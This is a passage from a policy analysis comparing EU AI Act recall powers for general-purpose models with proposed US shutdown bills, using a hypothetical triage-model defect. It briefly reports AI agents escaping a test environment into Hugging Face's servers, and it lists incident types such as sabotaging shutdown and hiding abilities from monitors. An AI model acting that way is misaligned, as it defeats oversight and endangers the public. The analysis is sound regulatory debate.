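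The fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Lawfare also gives a lower ceiling of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 has only one ceiling. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for setting the amount, but the sentence granting the power covers only fines. So the AI Office can impose daily penalties over a system but seemingly not over a model, and a very rich company could pay the fine and keep a profitable model on sale. The Commission could presumably fine a company again for continued defiance, though the Act doesn't address this.

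Fines are also slow. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to answer, up from 14 in the draft. Its answer can be no longer than 50 pages plus annexes, and it can ask to see the file. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

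### Going to court

The Act contains little about the courts' role beyond a rule that the Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The other rules on that role follow from the EU treaties.

Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a company can ask the EU courts, normally within two months, to annul an act addressed to it if the act has binding legal effects. The Commission might argue that a request under Article 93 is only a preliminary step and that the company should wait and challenge the fine. That argument would be awkward because the company can be fined for ignoring the request. Suing does not suspend the request, so a company that wanted to keep its model on sale during the case would have to persuade a judge to suspend the request.

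Inaction is much harder to challenge. Article 265 of the same treaty allows a lawsuit against an institution that fails to act, but only after it has been formally called on to act and two months have passed. The lawsuit succeeds only if the institution had a duty to act, and the AI Act says the Commission "may" act, not that it must. If the Commission replies with reasons for doing nothing, the lawsuit normally can't proceed. A company that has complained about the model inside its own product can probably insist that the Commission examine the complaint carefully. The family of someone who died would find it very hard to secure even that.

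### The triage case again

Suppose the triage software from September 2028 was well made, and the fault lay in the language model it uses to read nurses' notes. The model has systemic risk and comes from another company, which has signed the Code. An update in August made the model play down nausea and back pain, which women having a heart attack report more often than men do.

At first, the hospital, the developer and the national authority act on the same dates as before. It doesn't matter to the authority whose component failed, because the developer is responsible for the software as a whole.

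On Monday 11 September the developer traces the fault and tells the model's provider, although Article 73 does not require it to. Under the Code, the provider must report to the AI Office by Thursday 21 September. Separately, the national authority's order of 4 October still gives the developer until 25 October to comply. The developer can switch to another model, or go back to the version from before the update if the provider still offers it. Either would make the software safe in all forty hospitals, but the faulty model would keep running in every other product built on it, possibly including an app that sorts ambulance calls.

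Only the Commission can deal with the model, and it is unclear which clause of Article 93 applies. Article 53 requires the provider to inform product makers of the model's capabilities and limitations, so the compliance clause would help if the provider had known about the fault and not disclosed it. Article 53 doesn't require the model to be accurate. The mitigation clause requires a systemic risk, which the Act defines as a risk specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities". Misreading a symptom looks more like a lack of capability, although the number of products affected and the danger to public health are reasons to call the risk systemic.

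The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall may be the only one that fits an ordinary but deadly defect, even though its measures are the most severe. Under it, the Commission could ask the provider to stop supplying the August version, or to bar medical uses until it has fixed the fault. An interim order would raise the same problem as the compliance clause, since the Commission would first have to say which rule the provider had apparently broken.

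Others can press the Commission to act. The developer can complain under *Article 89*, which gives that right to companies that build on a model, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a channel for them. The complaint must name the provisions that the provider infringed. Orrick notes that the national authority can also ask the Commission to use its powers. The Commission may decline both requests, and by the developer's deadline on 25 October, the model's provider may have received only a letter asking for documents.

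The table compares the ordinary procedures and leaves out the disputed interim measures.

| | High-risk system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A risk and a breach of the Act; a remaining risk despite compliance; or a serious risk that nothing short of recall can remove | For mitigation, an evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern; for recall, only "necessary and appropriate" |
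| Decision-maker | National authority; the AI Office for most systems built on the provider's own model | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| Deadline | Measures within 7 days of an incident report; at most 15 working days for the company to carry out a national order after a breach | None for the Commission, which sets the company's time limit |
| Duty to act | Yes, once the authority has made the necessary findings | No |
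| Sanction | The national authority must itself restrict, withdraw or recall the system; the AI Office can fine the company and add daily penalties | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the Commission chooses to impose one |
| Review | National courts, or the EU courts for the AI Office; the Commission settles disputes between countries | The EU courts, with full power over fines, probable review of a request and very little over inaction |

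## The case for a binding power to recall AI models

The Commission can already fine a company that ignores a recall request, so advocates of a "binding" power want something more, but they differ on what. Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel and author of *The Law of Stop*, would require companies to keep their AI systems stoppable and give a public agency emergency authority to order a stop. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, want roughly the same for the largest developers. Several European groups ask only that the Commission use its existing powers and start early.

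None of them proposes a law requiring a regulator to recall a dangerous model by a deadline, though several of their arguments support one. Such a law would extend the EU's rule for high-risk systems to models.

### One fault in many products

Suppose fifty companies, not only the maker of the triage software, had built products on the model that played down women's symptoms. Authorities that act on products must evaluate them one at a time, after each developer has noticed that something is wrong and traced it to the model. The triage developer traced the fault within a week because a patient had died. The maker of an app that gives slightly bad health advice might never look. Some of the fifty products would not be high-risk, so their makers would have no reporting duty under Article 73. A restriction on the model would reach all fifty at once, including products that no authority has heard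 of.

A recall also reaches products where the fault does no harm, such as a program that translates menus. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised this worry about the American bill, since many businesses now depend on a few models. Supporters reply that an order can be narrower than a shutdown. Perez would require every order to identify the activity to be stopped, limit disruption to other users, give reasons and set the conditions for resuming. The order would lapse after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and affected companies could get a prompt review.

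The reply works well in the triage case, because moving every customer back to the version before the August update would remove the fault and keep all fifty products running. It works less well when nobody can separate the dangerous use from the rest. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone because a US order required it to sort its users by nationality and it could not.

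Perez thinks that stopping the model is not enough, because instructions that an AI agent (a program that uses a model to take actions by itself) has already sent to other software may still take effect. He therefore wants emergency powers over the companies that supply computing power, host models or carry an agent's requests to other services, for use where necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. These companies would also have to agree before deployment on how to carry out a stop. He acknowledges that an attacker could impersonate the authority and use the stop mechanism as a weapon, so companies would need a way to check that an order is genuine.

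### How rare such powers are

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez surveyed forty instruments, mainly from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, to see what existing rules provide. He chose instruments that mainly govern AI systems or services, along with the technical standards and company policies used alongside them. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that ban a particular output, such as sexual deepfakes. He does not claim the list is complete.

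An instrument counted as having a binding stop requirement if it gave someone the power to order an interruption of a system or service, or imposed a duty to carry one out or make one possible. Cutting off a single misbehaving user did not count. Seven of the forty qualified:

- the EU's AI Act;
- California's AI Transparency Act;
- two Chinese regulations, on generative AI and on human-like AI services;
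- two South Korean framework acts;
- Vietnam's AI law.

Some of these provisions are limited. Under the Californian law, a developer must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output, but the system keeps running for everyone else. Vietnam's law goes much further, letting state agencies require a system's suspension or recall "when necessary" after a serious incident. Article 93(1)(c) of the AI Act is the only binding provision in the survey that reaches the general-purpose model itself. It leaves the decision to the Commission, so no instrument in the survey obliges a public authority to recall a model.

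Seven in forty somewhat exaggerates the scarcity. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots. Perez's table groups these as one entry, and counting them that way gives seven in twenty-eight. Several others are voluntary standards or company policies, which cannot contain binding legal rules. The survey also leaves out general laws such as export controls, which the US government used in June. Its findings help American campaigners more than European ones, because the EU already has the power that the United States lacks.

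### A firmer rule for the hiring tool than for the model

In Europe, the stronger complaint is that the rules are inconsistent, because the duty to act is weakest where a single fault can do the most damage. If company B's hiring tool endangers applicants' rights and breaks the Act, the national authority will have to order a remedy, and B will have at most 15 working days to carry it out. If the cause lies in company A's model, which may also be built into software that grades exams and scores borrowers, the Commission may decide to do nothing.

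A reasonable argument for the difference is that product law judges a product against its intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. A bias that is intolerable in recruitment may not matter in a program that sorts holiday photos. A duty to recall models would need a standard for when a model is too dangerous regardless of its use, and regulators have not agreed on one.

But the Act has a systemic-risk category for models that are dangerous whatever product they end up in. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No high-risk product played a part, so a duty to recall high-risk products would not have helped. The defence of the present rule is therefore fairly good for ordinary defects but poor for models with systemic risk. A recall duty limited to those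 models would be the easiest to justify.

### Pressure on the regulator

The Commission enforces the AI Act and also negotiates trade for the EU, and most of the leading models on the European market come from American companies. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter* (2025) had already urged Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to stand firm against US pressure over EU digital laws, a month after the EU and US agreed a trade deal.

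As long as the Commission can choose whether to recall a model, recalling an American one is a political act for which the US government can retaliate. If the law required a recall by a set deadline once a fixed trigger was met, the Commission could answer that it had no choice.

Even with a duty, somebody would have to decide whether the facts met the trigger, as national authorities do with "serious risk", and a frightened regulator could decide that they did not. The pressure on the regulator would therefore remain, but at an earlier stage. Even so, a finding is harder to distort than a discretionary choice, because it has to rest on evidence. If the Act said "shall" instead of "may", a member state or the European Parliament could also sue the Commission for failing to act, although private individuals would still find it hard to get a case heard.

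Perez suggests a milder rule for high-risk systems that could also suit general-purpose models. If a deployer supplied credible evidence that a system might need to be stopped, the authority would have to evaluate it and issue a reasoned decision within a set period, though it could still decide against a recall. For models, this would probably provide most of the protection against pressure with a lower risk of unnecessary recalls.

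European campaigners have so far asked for less than that. Before enforcement began in August, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to von der Leyen and the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, urging them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face break-in with "silence".

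A duty to recall could even work against Touzet's proposal. She wants the AI Office to concentrate its roughly 35 enforcement staff on the few companies with the most capable models, without waiting for a major incident. If incidents triggered the duty, how those staff spent their time would depend on where incidents happened. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the 2027 budget, but fixed deadlines would require either even more staff or a narrow trigger.

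### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, has a narrow trigger and shows how hard it is to write one. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

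The companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means one of four things:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

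If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that such an incident has occurred, the Secretary "may" order proportionate action, from slowing the system to shutting it down. The company carries out the order itself, and officials get no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The company must preserve the model's parameters and records, and tell users where practicable. It can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and the request fails if the Secretary has not answered after five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. The bill therefore lets the government issue binding orders but, like the AI Act, leaves it to decide whether to use that power. Perez also notes that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for switching a system back on.

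In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face break-in and the June withdrawal, for which the government had to "awkwardly use an export law". As drafted, the bill may cover neither. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the break-in began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, but the bill would still apply only if OpenAI offered the system to outsiders. In June, the government was concerned about a way around the models' safeguards, which does not clearly fit any of the bill's four categories. The death of the woman in the triage case would not count either, because the threshold is ten.

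Congress could widen the list. Perez's test of imminent harm would let an agency act before any damage occurs, but it would also require more judgement, which a fixed trigger is supposed to limit.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. At an event in October, Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, also supported requiring a kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes two rival plans. One from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards,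 and another from Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would let federal inspectors order emergency shutdowns.

### Whether the threat of an order speeds up recalls

A company that expects an order has good reason to act before it arrives, because it can then choose the remedy, the date and the public explanation. The strength of that reason depends on how much waiting would cost. Defying an emergency order under the American bill could cost up to $20 million a day, so a company with a turnover of $500 million could lose a year's revenue in 25 days. The most that the EU could fine a company of that size for refusing a request is €15 million, or about one day of the American penalty. For Alphabet, the EU's maximum fine of more than €9 billion exceeds a full year of American penalties, about $7.3 billion. But the EU would impose its fine only at the end of a long procedure, while the American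 total would grow each day the company refused.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, instead warns in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and then stop competing to do better. Companies seem to compete little on recall, however. Perez examined the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found commitments to delay or withhold development or release, but none to halt a model that is already running. All three accepted the recall clause in the EU's Code of Practice, although the Code exists because of the AI Act.

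Thierer also doubts that the government could act fast enough to stop a cyberattack, and this objection is more convincing. Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion itself, before it knew where the attack came from. Because the deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days, a recall order would do more against a fault that persists for weeks in many products than against an attack in progress.

### What the case depends on

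A binding power is worth having only if recall works on software. Recalling a car with a faulty airbag leads to a repair that would otherwise not happen, but software companies send out corrections all the time. To be useful, a recall order must make those corrections faster or more reliable, or take a product out of use when no correction exists.

It must also be possible to withdraw the model. A company can cut off access to a model on its own servers, but it cannot delete copies that other people have downloaded. Perez's study of recorded incidents suggests that the technical means to stop AI agents are missing more often than the legal authority to do so.

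The argument for a duty rather than a power also assumes that regulators will not use their discretion. If the Commission asks for restrictions whenever a model needs them, a duty would add little except rigidity. The AI Office has called "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), and may use its formal powers if those talks do not resolve its concerns. That approach could lead to a quick fix or months of correspondence, depending on how long the AI Office is willing to talk.

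## The case for discretion, and the case against recalling software

Defenders of the Commission's discretion and opponents of software recalls both reject a duty to recall models. The defenders trust a regulator to choose well if the law gives it discretion, while the opponents mostly fear what it would choose. The opponents' main example is the American order of June 2026, when officials had broad discretion.

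### Why the choice might belong to the Commission

If a death in an emergency department set a deadline for the Commission to act, the Commission would have to choose a measure for all fifty products built on the triage software's model. It would have evidence from only one of them, and the fault may be harmless in most. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) make a related point about an early draft of the AI Act in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*. Product-safety law starts from a harm and works backward to the measures that would prevent it, and they think this approach suits a versatile technology badly. Random errors in the data matter a great deal in a self-driving car but much less in software that only recommends options to a person.

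Critics of recalling software would rather make companies pay for the harm they cause, so that each company has a reason to know what data it used and how to retrain its system. Liability could work alongside a recall power but can't replace one, because the faulty version keeps running during the dispute over compensation.

Evidence about models is also uncertain. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examined proposals to license and audit AI in the United States and found no agreed technical standards and no agency with the resources to do the audits. One of their examples is a classroom exercise at MIT, which suggested that chatbots could help students without scientific training cause a pandemic. Guha and colleagues argued that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers.

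The example is now out of date, because Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that one of the company's models found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities this year, including some in every major operating system and browser. But a regulator that wants to stop a dangerous capability still has to work out what the model adds to what people can already get elsewhere, and a fixed deadline might not leave enough time for that. This uncertainty is a reason to let the Commission choose the measure, but a poor reason to let it decide not to investigate.

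The provider usually knows the most because it has the logs, the training data and the earlier versions. In the triage case, it could probably restore the version from before the August update within hours, while the AI Office was still drafting a request for documents. The Commission's approach relies on this advantage. An official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers, and a Commission spokesman reserved recall for "extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

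Repair is less certain when it is expensive. Restoring an old version costs a provider little, but Kretschmer and colleagues point out that collecting new data and retraining a model can cost a company more than the company gains, even if society would benefit. A provider in that position has a reason to dispute the fault.

A duty to recall could also make companies less candid. The Commission learns of most incidents from the provider's own reports, and a provider that knew each report might start a countdown to a recall would be tempted to report less. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* raises the same problem about American safety testing and proposes review thresholds that do not depend on what companies volunteer. The same fix would work for a recall duty. The Commission's own finding could trigger the duty, and companies that hide an incident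 could face heavy fines.

### Whether commitments are faster than orders

The main advantage of binding commitments, which the AI Act borrows from EU competition law, is speed. A company that has written its own remedy has little reason to challenge it in court, and can start carrying it out while a contested order would still be before a court.

Competition law gives mixed evidence that negotiation saves time. In 2009 the Commission accepted Microsoft's promise to show Windows users a choice of web browsers. From 2011 an updated version of Windows left out the choice screen for more than a year, and about 15 million people were not shown it. The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013. Negotiation can also delay enforcement. The Commission opened a case in 2010 over how Google displayed shopping results, spent years on successive offers from the company, found them inadequate and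 fined it €2.42 billion in 2017.

A dangerous model is a harder case than a browser menu because the harm continues while the Commission and the provider negotiate. The Commission would also lack the clear power it used against Microsoft to fine a company for breaking a commitment. Commitments seem most useful when the provider accepts that there is a fault and disagrees only about how to fix it. If the provider denies the fault, the Commission needs a deadline for the talks and a measure it can take if they fail.

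### Why recall may be the wrong tool for software

The provider of a hosted model can fix it for every customer at once, so customers do not have to send it back for repair like a recalled car. Ordering a recall therefore means either telling the provider to release a fix, which it may already be preparing, or making it shut the model down. Critics think ordering a fix is pointless and a shutdown is too drastic.

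The argument that companies can patch models quickly works well when a company has a fix and wants to release it. It is much weaker when the company doesn't think anything is broken. In June, the US government objected to a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and that people could do the same with other models already in use. Its ability to patch the model quickly did not resolve the disagreement over whether a fix was needed.

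A sudden cut-off also hurts people who have done nothing wrong. Michelle Lopes Maldonado makes this argument most fully in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. She cites British lawmakers, who noted that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5, one of the two models, when it went offline. She expects careful buyers to respond by splitting their work between suppliers or keeping the best American models out of critical operations. She calls this a tax on productivity that falls hardest on those who use AI most seriously.

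A hospital should already have a fallback for ordinary outages, but starting it takes time. If the model behind its triage software were withdrawn at noon on a busy day, nurses would have to rank every patient by hand that afternoon, and some patients might be worse off than with the faulty software.

Critics also fear that officials would use a broad power arbitrarily. Maldonado complains that in June the government presented its evidence orally and then settled the matter in private letters, so other companies could not learn what had triggered or ended the order. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon at the time, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) reported in September that a court had struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting, though later that month an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under another law. Whoever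 is right, a company in such a dispute has reason to doubt that officials would use a recall power only for safety. An American company could have similar doubts about Brussels during a trade dispute.

Finally, customers may move to models that no regulator can reach. Maldonado calls the June withdrawal a gift to Chinese developers of open-weight models, which run on the customer's own machines. She wants the government to show, before it restricts a hosted model, that open-weight or foreign models do not already offer the same capability. Otherwise, in her view, the restriction does not improve security and pushes users toward models that nobody can patch or monitor.

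Her test is too strict for hosted models. A hosted model that works in any browser reaches many people who would never download and run an open-weight equivalent, so restricting it can reduce misuse even when an equivalent exists. The test also makes no sense for a defect, such as playing down women's heart attacks, because finding the same defect in three other models is a reason to act on all four.

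### Notice, time to repair and smaller measures

Despite these criticisms, Maldonado wants to keep the power to switch off a hosted model and have Congress define it. Her proposal borrows from security research, where whoever finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix. The government would privately notify the company of the problem in writing. The company would then have a defined period to respond, repair its safeguards and verify the repair, and it could appeal.

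Regulators would escalate only if the repair failed, and then in stages. They might put extra safeguards around one behaviour, such as writing code that exploits a vulnerability, while the company works on a fix. They might limit the most capable models to vetted users. Maldonado points out that the June dispute ended this way for the other model, Mythos 5, which was restored to about 100 vetted American institutions. Regulators would order a global shutdown only for a credible risk of catastrophic harm. Maldonado also suggests a common system for rating jailbreaks, so that "severe risk" means the same thing to regulators and companies.

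This would work fairly well in the triage case. The AI Office would send the provider the developer's test results and give it a few days to restore the earlier version. Until then, the provider would bar hospitals from using the August version. If the provider could not tell hospital use from other use, the fault would continue to do harm until the earlier version was restored.

EU law already gives model providers much of what Maldonado asks for, including a hearing, measures short of recall and access to the courts. But the only criterion it gives the Commission is that action be "necessary and appropriate." The Atlantic Council's proposals for Washington show what more detailed criteria would cover: which capabilities trigger a review, how to tell a bug that a company can patch from an emergency, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. The Commission could publish such guidelines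 without a new law.

The Atlantic Council's proposal for emergencies goes further. It would require the US government to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending public access to a widely used model, and to send that finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless the government had new evidence. The expiry date is sensible, but requiring ongoing harm would stop officials from acting on a danger until people had started to get hurt.

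### Proving the danger to a judge

Anthropic wants an even narrower power. Anthropic (2026) argued in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, that governments should be able to block dangerous models, and it listed several ways to prevent abuse of this power. For example, an agency might have to ask a court for every measure. Alternatively, it might act at once if a catastrophe were imminent, but the measure would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

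The draft bill that Anthropic then circulated among a few congressional offices, and that Politico revealed on 16 October, relies on the courts. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finding such a risk.

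Requiring a judge's approval would answer the complaint about arbitrary use, because officials would have to show their evidence to someone who does not work for them. A few oral claims would probably not be enough. Approval need not be slow. Under American workplace-safety law, the government already goes to court to stop imminently dangerous work, and a judge can grant a temporary order before hearing the employer.

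In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a partial defence of the bill by Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. Bullock prefers a stronger rival bill, but he accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit emergency powers, because they are the easiest for a president to abuse against an AI company he dislikes.

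The threshold would exclude almost everything that has gone wrong so far. The triage death would not meet it, because there were too few victims and the risk was of the wrong type. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) notes that fraud would also fall outside it. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), says that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused damage on that scale. The power might still have had some use, because the test concerns what a model might do next, but a department would have struggled to prove an *imminent* risk of that size after the Hugging Face break-in.

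### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group for AI safety, concluded that the bill would leave people less protected than existing law. The Commerce Department would have to explain in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the court would not defer to its judgement. The judge would have to consider the harm that an order does to the developer and others, but the bill does not mention the harm of leaving the model running. Calvin also reads the bill as stopping states from suspending models themselves.

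The one-sided instruction to judges is the worst of these flaws and the easiest to correct, but the ban on state action matters more in the long run. If Congress sets a very high federal threshold and also removes the states' powers, neither federal nor state authorities can act against a dangerous model that falls below it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's AI safety law, asked whether the draft met Anthropic's own condition for overriding state law, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026). In June, Anthropic had said Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the company's framework.

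Bullock objected that the bill did not license the evaluators, who would then compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome reviews. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that an evaluator chosen by the developer would often be the government's only source of information from inside the company, so a lenient one could leave the department with no evidence to show the judge when it tries to use its blocking power.

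Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied on 18 October. He defended the court's role because the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a guard against abuse, but he conceded that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the thresholds came from California law and should probably be reviewed. The company would rewrite the passage on state law so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He also noted that the draft let a court halt a model that a company uses only internally, which Mowshowitz acknowledged as a big improvement on earlier proposals. His remarks on blocking did not address what judges would have to weigh.

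Cimino added that the bill would not replace the government's export controls. If so, it would protect companies less than it appears to. The Commerce Department issued the June order under export controls, without going to a judge. It could do so again even if the bill became law, because the department would have to prove an imminent catastrophe in court only when using the power the bill covers.

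Anthropic has an obvious interest in this dispute. It lost the use of its two best models for nearly three weeks in June, and it sold shares to the public for the first time in November. Mother Jones reports that it spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Its views are also influential. Newsquawk (2026), citing Punchbowl, reported that disagreements with Anthropic had put a Senate deal on an AI bill on hold.

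The company's interest doesn't explain everything in its draft, which would also subject it to testing, outside evaluation and incident reporting. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, attacked the draft from the other side for covering too many companies, according to a Russian report, *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). A regulated company's interest is a reason to read its drafting closely, as Calvin did, but it doesn't make the case for involving a judge any better or worse.

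### What happens while the facts are unclear

Maldonado, Anthropic and most of its critics all want written conditions for acting, measures short of a full shutdown, and a way for the company to challenge an order. They disagree about what should happen before anyone knows how dangerous the model is.

The clearest alternative to Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July. It uses almost the same thresholds, but the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order first and defend it afterwards, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

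| | Who decides | Who must prove what | While the facts are unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 93 request | The Commission | The Commission must be able to justify the request in court | The model stays available until the Commission makes a request, which a lawsuit does not suspend |
| Maldonado's proposal | The regulator, after notice and time to repair | The government must show that the capability is not available elsewhere | The model stays available, with limits on the risky behaviour, unless there is a credible risk of catastrophe |
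| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge | The government must prove an imminent catastrophic risk before the model stops | The model stays available unless the judge halts it |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | The government must justify its order at a hearing, if the company asks for one | A provisional order can stop the model for up to 45 days |

Both American bills put the burden of proof on the government, so they differ mainly in who bears the harm caused by delay. If a dangerous model stays available, the public bears it. If the government stops a safe model, the company and its customers bear the losses for up to 45 days. Mowshowitz would take a model down first and argue later, because some AI disasters would be impossible to undo, whereas a court could quickly reverse a mistaken order. This argument is persuasive for the catastrophes that the FRONTIER Act covers,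 but less so for an ordinary defect in a model that hospitals depend on, because withdrawing the model could also cause deaths, which a court could not reverse.

Neither bill requires anyone to stop a model. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post by the Canary Institute, notes that the FRONTIER Act requires licensed evaluators to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, but that the requirement covers only about five companies and the Secretary does not have to act on a referral. Officials have to meet a burden of proof only if they want to act.

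Requiring more proof for more drastic measures could narrow the disagreement. The FRONTIER Act does this for longer orders. A preliminary determination is enough for the first 45 days, but a 90-day order requires a full written finding, and a renewal requires a new one. Anthropic's draft requires proof of imminent catastrophe even for a restriction. For the triage model, the developer's test results would be enough to ask the provider to restore the July version overnight, since a mistake would do almost no harm. The AI Office should test the model before asking the provider to withdraw it from all fifty products.

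## What recall has done for software in cars and medical devices

American regulators have applied recall law to software in cars and medical devices for years, and enough of the cases are public to test the argument that recall orders add nothing because companies patch their software anyway. In the United States, "recall" also covers repairs, even ones that a car downloads by itself. Under the AI Act, most of these US recalls would be corrections, not recalls.

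### Why a wireless update counts as a recall

Under US vehicle safety law, a manufacturer that decides its cars have a safety defect must report it within five working days to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. A safety defect is a flaw that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents or injuries. The manufacturer must also notify owners and provide a free remedy. These duties apply however the repair is delivered, so a manufacturer that fixes dangerous software with a download has the same obligations as one that replaces airbags.

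NHTSA can also order a recall. It must first investigate and hear the manufacturer, but if it then finds a safety defect, the statute requires it to order notice and a remedy. The EU rule for high-risk systems is similar. Manufacturers nearly always file before NHTSA gets that far, which is why they call their recalls "voluntary". The term is only partly accurate, because once a company accepts that there is a defect, it must give notice and provide a free remedy.

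Many updates that make a car safer never become recalls. Cars using Tesla's "actually smart summon" feature, which lets owners move a car around a parking area by phone, kept hitting gates and parked cars, and Tesla improved the feature through ordinary updates. NHTSA closed its investigation of about 2.59 million cars in April 2026 because the incidents were infrequent and had injured nobody, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. The agency said that closing the case did not mean there was no defect. In less obvious cases, the company first decides whether an update counts as a recall, and it has reasons to prefer that the update doesn't.

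### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and controls the car's speed while the driver remains responsible. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes and excluded about half, mostly for lack of data or because Autopilot had played no part. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three patterns. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Thirteen of the 467 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

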